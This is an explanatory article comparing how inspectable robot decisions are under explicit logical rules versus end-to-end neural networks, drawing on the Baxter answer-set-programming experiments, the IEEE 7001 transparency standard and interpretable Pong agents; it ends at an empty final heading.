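# Are robot decisions made by explicit logical rules easier to inspect than those of end-to-end neural networks?

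## What it means to inspect a robot's decision

Autonomous robots use sensor readings to choose their movements. Engineers build them to do this in two broad ways. Symbolic systems apply explicit written rules to a list of facts about the scene. Other robots use a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on examples until it produces suitable movements directly. Many roboticists think symbolic systems are easier to inspect. In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, an overview of work that combines the two approaches, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues credit symbolic systems with verifiability and explainability and write that neural networks lack both.

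### One decision, two designs

A robot arm is at a table where a blue block sits on top of an orange one. Someone asks the robot to put the orange block in a box. The robot picks up the blue block first, and a bystander wants to know why.

Suppose the arm belongs to a hybrid robot system, in which explicit symbolic reasoning chooses the actions and neural networks handle perception, movement or both. An inspector who opens it finds a relational representation, that is, a description of the scene as named relations between objects: on(blue, orange) and on(orange, table). The goal is there too, as in(orange, box). Then come the rules, explicit conditional statements that the system applies when it decides. Under one rule, the arm may lift an object only if the object is clear, meaning that nothing rests on it. Under another, if the arm needs an object that is not clear, it picks up whatever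 is on top. The derivation, the chain of rules and facts from which the action follows, is short:

1. To reach in(orange, box), the arm must lift the orange block.
2. Lifting the orange block requires clear(orange).
3. Since on(blue, orange) holds, clear(orange) is false.
4. The arm therefore picks up the blue block.

An inspector can check each line of the derivation against the rules and the facts, but the derivation does not show where the fact on(blue, orange) came from. In a typical hybrid system, a neural network computed it from the camera image, and that network is no more readable than any other neural network.

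Now suppose the arm runs an end-to-end policy: one trained network that maps sensor input to actions, with no hand-readable step required in between. The most prominent kind today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. To make a VLA, engineers start from a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa write the result as

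$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \quad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \quad A_t = [a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the position of the robot's joints, and $A_t$ for the next $H$ motor commands. In the example, $A_t$ is a short run of commands that moves the gripper toward the blue block. An inspector with access to the model can record all the weights and activations that produce $A_t$. The weights are the numbers fixed by training (most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion of them), and the activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for this particular image. None of these numbers has a label such as "the orange block is not clear". The network may represent something equivalent across many activations, but finding it is a research project in its own right.

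### Systems in between

Most real systems lie between these two. Even among VLAs, Kadam and Parsa distinguish three architectures. RT-2 is monolithic, meaning that a single network maps images to actions. In a dual-system model, a slow network that handles vision and language passes a list of numbers with no fixed meaning to a fast network that handles movement. In a hierarchical model, a high-level network takes the instruction and all the camera images so far and produces a readable intermediate step, $z_t$. A low-level network, trained separately, turns $z_t$, the current images and the joint positions into motor commands.

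The intermediate $z_t$ can be a subtask in plain language ("pick up the blue block"), a path drawn on the camera image or a picture of the goal. How much a reader learns from it depends on what each network receives. The instruction $\ell_t$ reaches the low-level network only through $z_t$, so the readable step carries the command. But the low-level network also receives the images $I_t$ directly, and it can respond to details that $z_t$ leaves out. Since $z_t$ is itself the output of a network, someone who reads "pick up the blue block" knows what the robot is about to do but not why the network produced that subtask.

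Other designs are closer to the symbolic end. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Weights or Skills?*, survey robots for which a language model writes a program from ready-made perception and control routines. People can read and edit the program like any other code, but they can't do the same with the model that wrote it. In other systems, a network only chooses among previously trained skills. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes these systems from its definition of a VLA. An inspector can therefore learn little from a label such as "neural" or "symbolic" and has to find out which steps of a given system are readable.

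### Three jobs of inspection

People inspect robots for different purposes. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that the engineering body IEEE has since adopted as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

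A user wants an explanation of one decision. At level 3 of the users' scale, the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?". In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged both abilities to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. For the blue block, rewriting the four-line derivation as a sentence would answer the "why" question.

A certifier has to judge the whole policy before anyone uses it. Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which Winfield and colleagues sum up respectively as "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" For a robot that runs on rules, validation means checking whether everything the rules permit is what the users want. The rule about clearing an object applies to anything on top of it, so a careful reader can see before any trial that the robot would treat a full cup of water like a blue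 block. An end-to-end policy has no such rule to read, so the certifier has to set up scenes with cups in them or go through the training data. The standard includes the composition and origin of that data among the evidence for systems that learn.

An investigator looks for the cause after something has gone wrong. At level 2 of the investigators' scale, the robot keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. A robot with an end-to-end policy can meet level 2 as well as any other robot, but level 4 requires the system to have reasons in a form that someone can log. In a hybrid system, a log of facts and rules would help an investigator tell whether the cause was a false fact, a bad rule or a gripper that slipped.

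Meeting one group's requirements does not ensure that a robot meets another's. Winfield and colleagues treat these requirements as independent, and a robot that can answer "why" may still leave an investigator without usable evidence.

### Three tests of an account

The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a behavior, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Under this definition, any account of a robot's decision can be tested for faithfulness and usability. Accounts of a symbolic system's decisions also need a test of what the symbols mean.

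An account of a decision is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. In the hybrid robot system, the derivation is the computation that selected the action, so a printout of it is faithful for that step. A separate program that monitored the arm and generated a likely reason could print the same four lines with no connection to the cause, and a reader could not tell the two printouts apart from the text alone.

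Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it is meant to name. A person reads on(blue, orange) as "the blue block rests on the orange one", but a network that learned the relation from one camera angle might in effect be detecting "blue appears just above orange in the picture". If someone puts the blue block on the table behind the orange one, the network may still output on(blue, orange). The derivation would then be valid and faithful, but its reader would believe something false. The risk is greater when the symbols themselves come from training. Ugur and colleagues describe a robot whose network sorted objects into categories by compressing what it had learned into a layer of binary values. The categories correspond to words like "rollable" and "insertable", but the network produces only binary codes, which a person must interpret and name.

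How usable a record of a decision is depends on the reader as much as on the robot. A person can easily follow four lines but not four thousand, even if every line is true. The group that drafted the IEEE standard argued over whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation with context, since added context is an interpretation and can introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people over-confident in a model.

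### Rudin and Lipton

The dispute over which models people can read is older than VLAs, and two papers from outside robotics still shape it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued for models that are readable by design, and against building a second, simpler model to explain a black box. Rudin reasoned that if the second model always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. The two must therefore differ somewhere, and a reader cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

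A simple model that reproduces a system's outputs may not be faithful to how the system computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objected that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

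Rudin also called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. This evidence concerns structured data, where each input already has a meaning, unlike the pixels of a camera image. Rudin granted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For a robot, her argument is strongest after perception, once the system has facts to reason over.

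Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no class of model is inherently readable, including rule-based systems and decision trees. A large enough rule list, he wrote, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He distinguished several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, so a model whose inputs lack such meaning is not decomposable, which is the grounding problem again.

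Lipton also distinguished two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that is 20 questions deep needs at most 20 answers to explain one decision, yet it can have $2^{20}$ endpoints, a little over a million. A user could follow why a tree that large made a particular decision, but a certifier could not realistically read all of it.

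Rudin and Lipton agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin treats sparsity as a useful measure of readability for structured data, citing the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, so a rule base with thousands of entries would fail her standard too. They differ more on whether black boxes are necessary. Lipton warned that demanding transparency can mean giving up predictive power that people need, whereas Rudin wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Which of them is right about robots depends on whether designers can keep the readable part small and still have the robot do its task.

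### What reviews of neuro-symbolic work found

Hybrid robot systems are one kind of neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) graded 191 neuro-symbolic studies for explainability, based on whether a person can read the representation that links the network to the logic and whether a person can follow the decision itself.

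| Grade | Link between network and logic | Decision process | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Implicit | Implicit | 74 |
| Medium-low | Partly explicit | Partly explicit | 110 |
| Medium | Only one of the two is fully explicit | | 3 |
| Medium-high | Explicit | Explicit | 1 |
| High | None needed: both use one representation | Explicit | 3 |

By this count, 184 of the 191 studies, or 96%, fall into the bottom two grades. The grading is strict. One study in the lowest grade draws its conclusions from explicit logical rules, but a neural network supplies the concepts, such as color and shape, in a way that nobody can observe directly. The blue-block robot has much the same structure and might well receive a low grade too, even though it produces a derivation. The three studies at the top all use logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula,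 and two of them learn from databases of ready-made facts rather than camera images. Zhang and Sheng graded only the systems' designs, so their figures measure how much of each system can be read, not whether anyone managed to read it.

In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022, all but two of which aimed at interpretability. They set aside papers that learn rules outright and sorted 34 by the kind of explanation they gave. Of these, 24 built the explanation into the decision process, 8 added it afterwards and 2 were unclear. So even in a field promoted for its readable symbols, about a quarter of these methods gave the kind of explanation that Rudin warned against. Michel--Delétie and Sarker also found that researchers rarely assessed whether their explanations matched the actual decision process,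 and identified only five papers that had tested explanations on users.

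## A tabletop robot that answers "why" from its own rules

The blue-block robot closely resembles a real one. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a two-armed Baxter robot programmed to rearrange cubes, fruit and other small objects on a table and to answer questions about what it had done. The software builds each answer from the rules and facts the robot used for planning. The Baxter could already answer the kind of "why" question that Winfield and colleagues still judged beyond the state of the art in 2021, though only about one table and in a small, fixed vocabulary.

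### An old question about blocks

Programs have answered "why" questions about their own actions for half a century. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972), took typed English commands and moved blocks and pyramids with a simulated arm. It recorded each goal and its subgoals, so when a user asked why it had moved a block, it could reply with the goal that the move served. If the user kept asking "why?", it gave each higher goal in turn until it reached the original command.

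SHRDLU's blocks existed only as entries in a database, which was always accurate, and Winograd had written the rules himself. Mota and Sridharan's robot has to work out where things are from camera images, and some of its readings are wrong. Some of its rules may also be missing at the start. It therefore needs a logic that lets it draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it later.

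### Answer set programming

Mota and Sridharan chose answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program is a list of rules of the form

$$a \leftarrow b_1, \ldots, b_m, \text{not } c_1, \ldots, \text{not } c_n$$

Each letter stands for a literal, which is either a simple statement such as on(can, block) or the denial of one, ¬on(can, block). The literal to the left of the arrow is the head of the rule, and everything to the right is the body. According to *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), the program derives $a$ if it can derive every $b$ and cannot derive any $c$. A rule with no body is a fact.

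ASP has two kinds of negation: ¬p means that p is false, while "not p", known as default negation, means only that the program has no grounds for p, so p may be false or unknown. The difference matters for a robot with unreliable sensors. In *Cognition and Control in Integrated Robot Systems*, a set of lectures, Sridharan (2026) gives the rule that a robot cannot put an object down if "not in_hand(robot, object)". The rule applies both when the robot knows its hand is empty and when it can't tell. If the rule used ¬ instead of "not", a robot that was unsure of its grip could try to put down something it had never picked up.

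Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined in 1988 what follows from such a program, and *Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) describes their definition as still the commonly agreed one for simple programs. To test a candidate set of literals, $X$, we delete every rule whose body contains "not c" for some c in $X$, then remove the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. This leaves a simpler program, $\Pi^X$. According to *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), $X$ is an answer set if it satisfies every rule in $\Pi^X$ and no smaller subset of $X$ does.

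A standard example has one fact, bird(tweety), and one rule, that X flies if X is a bird and "not penguin(X)". The candidate {bird(tweety), flies(tweety)} does not contain penguin(tweety), so the rule loses its "not" condition and becomes "tweety flies if tweety is a bird". The smallest set that satisfies this rule and the fact is the candidate itself, so the candidate is an answer set. If we add the fact penguin(tweety), every candidate must contain it, which removes the flying rule and leaves {bird(tweety), penguin(tweety)} as the only answer set. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

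The requirement that no smaller set will do also makes the robot's conclusions traceable, because it excludes any literal that no rule supports. Every literal in an answer set is therefore a fact or the head of a rule whose body holds, and software can find and display that rule.

### Three kinds of rule

Mota and Sridharan first write the robot's knowledge in an action language, a notation for how actions change a scene, and software translates it into ASP. The language has three kinds of rule, which they call axioms. In slightly shortened notation, their examples are:

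| Kind | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal law | `putdown(rob1, A, B)` causes `on(A, B)` | Putting A down on B results in A being on B |
| State constraint | `above(A, B)` if `below(B, A)` | If B is below A, then A is above B |
| Executability condition | impossible `pickup(rob1, A)` if `below(A, B)` | The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another |

The translation adds time steps, so the third rule becomes "¬occurs(pickup(rob1, A), I) if holds(below(A, B), I)", where I is the step number. The software also adds inertia rules, under which things stay as they are unless something changes them.

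Designers can also write defaults, which hold unless there is evidence against them. In *There and Back Again*, Sridharan, Benz and colleagues encode "clean plates are usually in the kitchen" for a simulated restaurant robot by giving the rule a condition that begins with "not". The group uses CR-Prolog, a dialect of ASP that also has consistency-restoring rules. With these rules, the robot can assume an exception to a default when its knowledge would otherwise contradict itself.

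To plan, the robot adds its goal to the program and searches for an answer set in which the goal comes true. That answer set lists what holds at every step and which actions occur, so the plan is its list of "occurs" literals. The robot first uses its rules to judge whether an object is hidden from view or a stack is unstable, and it trains an image-recognition network only for the cases that the rules cannot settle. Separate probabilistic software detects the objects and moves the arm. The Baxter is therefore a hybrid system in which logic alone chooses the high-level actions.

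### Tracing a belief

Mota and Sridharan call the literals in the answer set the robot's beliefs. To explain one, the software builds a proof tree:

1. Find every rule whose head matches the belief.
2. Replace the variables in the rule's body with objects from the scene, and check whether the answer set contains the resulting literals.
3. For each rule that passes, add a branch to the tree, whose root is the original belief, and store the rule and the supporting literals there.
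4. Treat each supporting literal as a new belief to explain, and repeat from step 1 until no branch has a further supporting rule.

One simulated scene contains a pitcher, a red block, and a white block with a green can on it. The robot's goal is to have the pitcher on the red block. It moves the can to the table, puts the white block on the can, and then puts the pitcher on the red block. A person asks, "Why did you not pick up the white block at step 0?"

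The belief to explain is ¬occurs(pickup(rob1, white_block), 0). It matches the head of the executability condition, with the white block as A. The rule's body requires the white block to be below something at step 0, and the answer set contains below(white_block, green_can) for that step, so the software adds a branch. It then looks for support for "below" and finds that the can is on the block. No rule supports this fact, because it came from an image and the robot had not yet acted. The branch ends, and the software puts the last literal into a sentence template: "Because I observed the green can on the white block at step 0."

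The last literal in the published trace, on(white_block, green_can), has the two objects in the wrong order, although the sentence has them right. This is probably a misprint, and a reader can catch it only because each symbol in the trace has a stated meaning.

A trace can also end at one of the robot's own actions. Sridharan's lectures give a full tree for why the robot did not pick up a purple cube at step 3. The purple cube was below the blue cube, so the blue cube was above it, and it was there because the robot had put it on the purple cube at step 2. A second rule, that the robot cannot pick up anything while it is holding something, also matched the original belief, but that branch went no further because the robot's hand was empty by step 3. Other branches are circular, since "above" supports "below" and "below" supports "above". The software therefore has to select which path to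 report, and the 2021 version chose at random among the branches that supported the belief.

### "Why" and "why not"

To answer a "why" question about an action, the software checks each later action in the plan. It finds the executability conditions that could have prevented that later action and looks for a literal that was true before the action in question but no longer true afterwards. Suppose a person asks why the robot picked up the green can at step 0. The plan later includes picking up the white block, which is impossible while the block is below the can. The block was below the can at step 0 but not at step 1, so the robot replies that it had to pick up the white block, which "was below the green can".

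To answer a "why not" question, the software needs only the current step. It checks the rules that can block the action the robot did not take, called executability conditions, and reports any that applied. When asked why it did not put the white block on the mug, the robot answers that the mug has an irregular surface. One of its rules prohibits putting an object on such a surface.

The robot answers questions about its beliefs by using the tracing procedure directly. If it believes that an object is unstable, the trace might lead from "unstable" to "has a small base", and from there to the facts that the object is big and the one below it is small. The robot can also describe its whole plan without tracing, because the answer set already lists the actions.

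These answers are faithful in that they draw on the same rules and facts as the planner. But the software builds the tree from the finished answer set, so the tree doesn't record how the planner searched. It can show that an action was impossible, or that it made a later one possible, but not why the robot chose this plan over another that would also have worked. For example, the robot put the white block on the can when the table might have done just as well. If no rule prevented it from using the table, the "why not" procedure gives no reason for the choice. Mota and Sridharan do include a different kind of answer, that the robot left a toy pig alone because the pig was "not related to the goal", but their published steps for "why not" questions would not produce it.

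### Tests with real and simulated scenes

Mota and Sridharan set up 20 arrangements of five to seven real objects and gave the robot five goals for each, which produced 100 plans. They asked one question of each of the four types about every plan, 400 in total. They then did the same with 20 simulated scenes of seven to nine objects, for another 100 plans and 400 questions.

The tests compared the robot with and without the rules it had learned. The robot learns a rule when an action has a surprising result. If an expected effect does not appear, an executability condition may be missing, and if an unexpected effect appears, a causal law may be missing. The robot collects examples of the action in different starting conditions, fits a decision tree to them, and turns the well-supported branches into rules.

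To test how well the robot learned rules, Mota and Sridharan deleted five rules and ran the procedure 20 times. When they counted any departure from the original rule as an error, precision (the share of learned rules that were correct) was 69% and recall (the share of missing rules that the robot recovered) was 78%. When they accepted rules with unnecessary conditions, precision rose to 96% and recall to 95%. One such rule amounts to "after you put an object down, you are no longer holding it, provided that you were not holding some other object", and a person can see at once that the last condition is unnecessary.

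The learned rules made a large difference to the plans. In the table, sub-optimal plans reached the goal but took extra steps or assumed an unnecessary exception to a default.

| Plans | Real, without learned rules | Real, with | Simulated, without | Simulated, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 33% | 89% | 13% | 24% |
| Sub-optimal | 12% | 11% | 44% | 76% |
| Incorrect | 55% | 0% | 43% | 0% |

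Incorrect plans disappeared in both settings. In the more crowded simulated scenes, though, about three-quarters of the plans were still sub-optimal.

Precision is the share of literals in the robot's explanation that belonged in it, and recall is the share of expected literals that the explanation included. Each cell below gives the score without the learned rules, then with them.

| Question | Precision, real | Recall, real | Precision, simulated | Recall, simulated |
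|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 75% → 100% | 63% → 100% | 72% → 100% | 59% → 100% |
| Why X? | 72% → 94% | 65% → 94% | 66% → 95% | 59% → 95% |
| Why not X? | 100% → 96% | 69% → 100% | 87% → 95% | 63% → 100% |
| Why believe Y? | 96% → 100% | 96% → 100% | 95% → 100% | 91% → 100% |

Only precision on "why not" questions in real scenes fell, because the few remaining errors were mostly answers with extra literals. A repeat of the study in 2021 with twice as many scenes gave similar results. *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, by Sridharan, Mota and Leonardis, summarizes the repeat. According to Sridharan's lectures, precision on "why" questions in its real scenes rose from 76% to 95% and recall from 67% to 95%.

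The case for faithfulness rests on how the system works, because these scores are only indirect evidence of it. Mota and Sridharan produced the expected answers, partly by hand and partly by automatically selecting relevant literals. A robot with a missing rule might report exactly the reasons it had and still score badly, because the expected answer includes a reason it lacked. So the experiment mainly shows that a robot with better rules gives answers closer to those its designers would give.

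Mota and Sridharan also did not measure whether the explanations help anyone, for example by asking users to predict the robot's next move or find a fault from its answers, and they did not test an end-to-end policy. Sridharan and Mota (2022) did compare a related system with deep networks in *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics*, but the task was to judge whether objects were hidden or stacks were unstable. Sridharan argues in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* that deep networks, including VLAs, are opaque, and that researchers who trace a decision to particular nodes often cannot say what those nodes mean. That may well be right, but the Baxter experiments provide no evidence on it.

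### Where the trace stops

When a person keeps asking "why", the Baxter soon answers "because I observed it". At that point the person is relying on the robot's perception, not its rules. The robot's vision software gives each observation a probability, and if the probability is high enough, the program treats the observation as certain. The answer omits the probability, so the robot uses the same words for a relation it saw clearly and for one that only just passed the threshold.

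Mota and Sridharan report that the robot misread spatial relations about 15% of the time. If such errors were independent, an explanation that relied on three observed relations would have all three right only about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The robot can catch some errors, because its logic lets it revise its beliefs when a later observation contradicts an earlier one. But Mota and Sridharan do not report how many of the answers they scored relied on a misread relation.

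An inspector can go a little further than "I observed it". In the related system, Sridharan and Mota first give each spatial word a general, hand-written meaning. The robot then uses images and human feedback to refine that meaning into histograms of how objects are typically placed when one is, say, "behind" the other. These histograms are much easier to examine than the weights of a deep network, but the explanations do not include them. The grounding problem therefore remains for anyone who reads only the trace, as it does for some driving models that learn their own symbols.

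The robot's rules also limit what it can explain. In one exchange, the robot said that it had not picked up the green can at step 5 because the white block was on it. To explain why it believed that, it needed the causal law that connects putting an object down with the object being "on" something. Once it had learned that law, it could answer that it had put the block there at step 4. The rules also change as the robot learns. Each learned rule weakens if the robot neither uses it nor learns it again, and the robot eventually deletes weak rules. A certifier would therefore need to keep checking the rules, because those approved one month may differ from those the robot uses the next.

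### Clancey's objection

A complete trace of correct rules can still leave out reasons that an inspector needs. William Clancey made this point in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), a study of MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. MYCIN could show the rules behind its advice, including one against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule does not include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when a child's life is at risk.

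Clancey also found that the conditions in a rule can have purposes that nobody wrote down. One MYCIN rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age condition was there only to keep the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A reader who didn't know this could easily mistake age for medical evidence.

The Baxter robot has the same gap. It can report that it did not pick up the white block because the can was on top, but it cannot explain why it should not lift an object with something on it. The obvious reason is that the upper object might fall. A person who knows this can see that the rule is too strict for a tray designed to carry cups, for example. Mota and Sridharan expect such exceptions and note that the robot may find that some objects sit safely on an irregular surface. Learned rules are justified by having enough supporting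 examples, but the proof tree does not include those examples.

The objection matters most for validation. A certifier can read the rule about lifting to learn what the robot will do, but needs outside knowledge about falling cups and cluttered tables to judge whether the robot should do it.

### Explanations for teammates

Sridharan's group has since worked on how much detail an explanation should contain. In an example from his lectures, a robot that moves books around a building first describes its trip room by room. When asked for more detail, it names the part of each room it passed through and the cover of each book. The robot can also explain why it believes that an encyclopedia is in a certain office. It replies that it had assumed the book was in the library, later observed that it was not, and inferred that it was in the office instead. An investigator could learn that the robot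 had acted on a false assumption, and when it discovered the error.

The newest systems explain decisions made in a team. In *Explainable Agency in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI*, Dodampegama and Sridharan describe REACT, a software agent that helps make breakfast in a simulated home with a partner it has not worked with before. REACT predicts what its partner will do using small decision trees learned from 100 recorded examples, and is right about 85% of the time. It then plans around these predictions with the same kind of logic as the Baxter. Asked why it did not look for the water glass, REACT answers that it predicted the human would find it. The trace can now end in a prediction, but an inspector can also read the tree that made it.

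REACT can also answer "what if" questions. The software simulates events up to the step in question, substitutes the hypothetical action and reports the result. It has a longer procedure for "why not" questions too. If no rule made the action impossible, it looks for a condition that the action needed and that was missing. Dodampegama and Sridharan put 32 questions to the agent in each of 10 scenes:

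| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do X? | 100% | 100% |
| Why did you not do X? | 89% | 99% |
| Why did you believe Y? | 88% | 94% |
| What would happen if…? | 100% | 78% |

The agent's answers to "what if" questions were accurate but left out about a fifth of what they should have included. The "human" in these tests was another ASP program. Dodampegama and Sridharan leave experiments with human-controlled avatars and physical robots to future work.

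The latest version, described in *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026), adds a large language model, GPT-4o mini. The model predicts the next household task so that the agent can prepare for it while finishing the current one. It also helps turn ordinary-language descriptions into new rules. In Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the model chooses from a list of known tasks, and a separate program checks its output. The logic still produces the plan, and an inspector can still trace an action to the task it serves. But if the agent fetches a pan because the language model predicted that dinner was next, the rules cannot explain that prediction.

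## A Pong player whose readable rules revealed a wrong goal

People knew most of the Baxter's rules in advance because its designers had written them. When an agent learns its rules by trial and error, reading them may reveal something unexpected. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from an agent that plays the video game Pong. The agent is not a robot, but it is relevant here because reading its rules exposed an error that its high scores had hidden.

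### From objects to actions

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and the first to 21 points wins. The game controls the opponent, which researchers call the enemy. An agent's score is its points minus the enemy's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

An ordinary deep agent is an end-to-end policy that takes recent screen images and outputs a button press. Delfosse and colleagues split this computation into three stages and named the result a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agent:

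$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the recent images, $\Omega_t$ for a list of objects, $\Gamma_t$ for relations between the objects, and $a_t$ for the action. The experiments used learning only in the last stage:

| Stage | Example of output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The ball, with its position, size and color | Given: separate software, OCAtari, reads them from the game's memory |
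| Relations | The vertical distance between ball and paddle | Given: people wrote the functions for distance, speed and so on |
| Action | Move up | Learned by trial and error, then extracted as a decision tree |

For the last stage, Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on 20 million frames of play, with points as the reward. They then fitted a decision tree to the network's choices. In a skiing game, for example, one path through the tree led to the action "right" because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

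The tree is a second model built to match a first, the arrangement Rudin warned about. The path through the tree shows how each move was chosen if the tree itself plays the game, but is only an approximation if the network plays. Delfosse and colleagues took their final scores from the best version saved during training, which suggests that the networks played the scored games. They therefore needed to check anything they read in a tree against the agents' behavior.

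### The enemy's paddle

In Delfosse and colleagues' Pong example, the tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, so the agent seemed to be at least partly ignoring the ball. The researchers then found that the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle was 99.6%.

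An agent that lined up with the enemy's paddle would therefore almost always be in the right place to hit the ball. Following the paddle and following the ball both earned points during training, so the score didn't show which one the agent was doing. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may have been the more reliable guide, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

To test this interpretation, they made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. The ball moved as before, but the SCoBot's score fell to about the level of random button presses. Deep agents trained on screen images failed in the same way, because they too had been using the enemy's paddle to locate the ball. Earlier importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had appeared to be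 watching the right things. The SCoBot's readable rules had therefore pointed to a flaw in the deep agents, whose networks nobody could read.

The repair was to delete the enemy from the list of objects, which also removed every relation involving it, and to retrain the agent. The average score in normal Pong was 17.2 before the repair and 17.5 after, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the enemy was invisible, the original agent played at random level, while the retrained agent played successfully. The retrained agent's success was almost guaranteed, because hiding the enemy changes nothing for an agent that never receives its position. The score of 17.5 is more informative because it shows that an agent can play just as well without the shortcut.

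### Scores against deep agents

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep agents in nine Atari games. For the "guided" agents below, people chose a shorter list of concepts and, in some games, added an extra reward.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
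| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The guided SCoBots beat the deep agents in seven of the nine games, so readable stages did not reduce performance much here. But the comparison favors SCoBots, because they received exact object positions while the deep agents worked from pixels. The deep agents were also far from their best, since the same kind of agent scored 20.9 in Pong and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games.

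### Learning to see the objects

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, removed the SCoBots' main advantage by training the first stage too. Their object detector learned from unlabeled images, partly by using motion to locate objects, and a second program sorted the detected objects into types. They then trained a network to choose actions and extracted a set of if-then rules from it. The table shows average scores over five games for their larger networks:

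| Game and concept list | Network, true objects | Rules, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, short | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Pong, full | 17.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Boxing, short | 78.8 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Boxing, full | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

With the short list of concepts, learned vision barely lowered the Pong rules' score. In Boxing, it lowered the best rules' score by more than 40%, and Grandien and colleagues judged the detector too inaccurate for competitive play. Errors in an early stage carry through to later ones.

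The Pong results with the full list show that extracted rules can be unfaithful to the network they came from. Even with true object positions, the network scored 17.4 and the rules only 4.8, so someone who read the rules to understand the network would be studying a much weaker player.

The detector did worst in the skiing game, where it labeled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a skiing agent on these labels. If they had, a rule about the distance from "player" to "flag" could have been about a tree, and a reader could not have detected the error from the rule alone.

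### Finding the flaw without the rules

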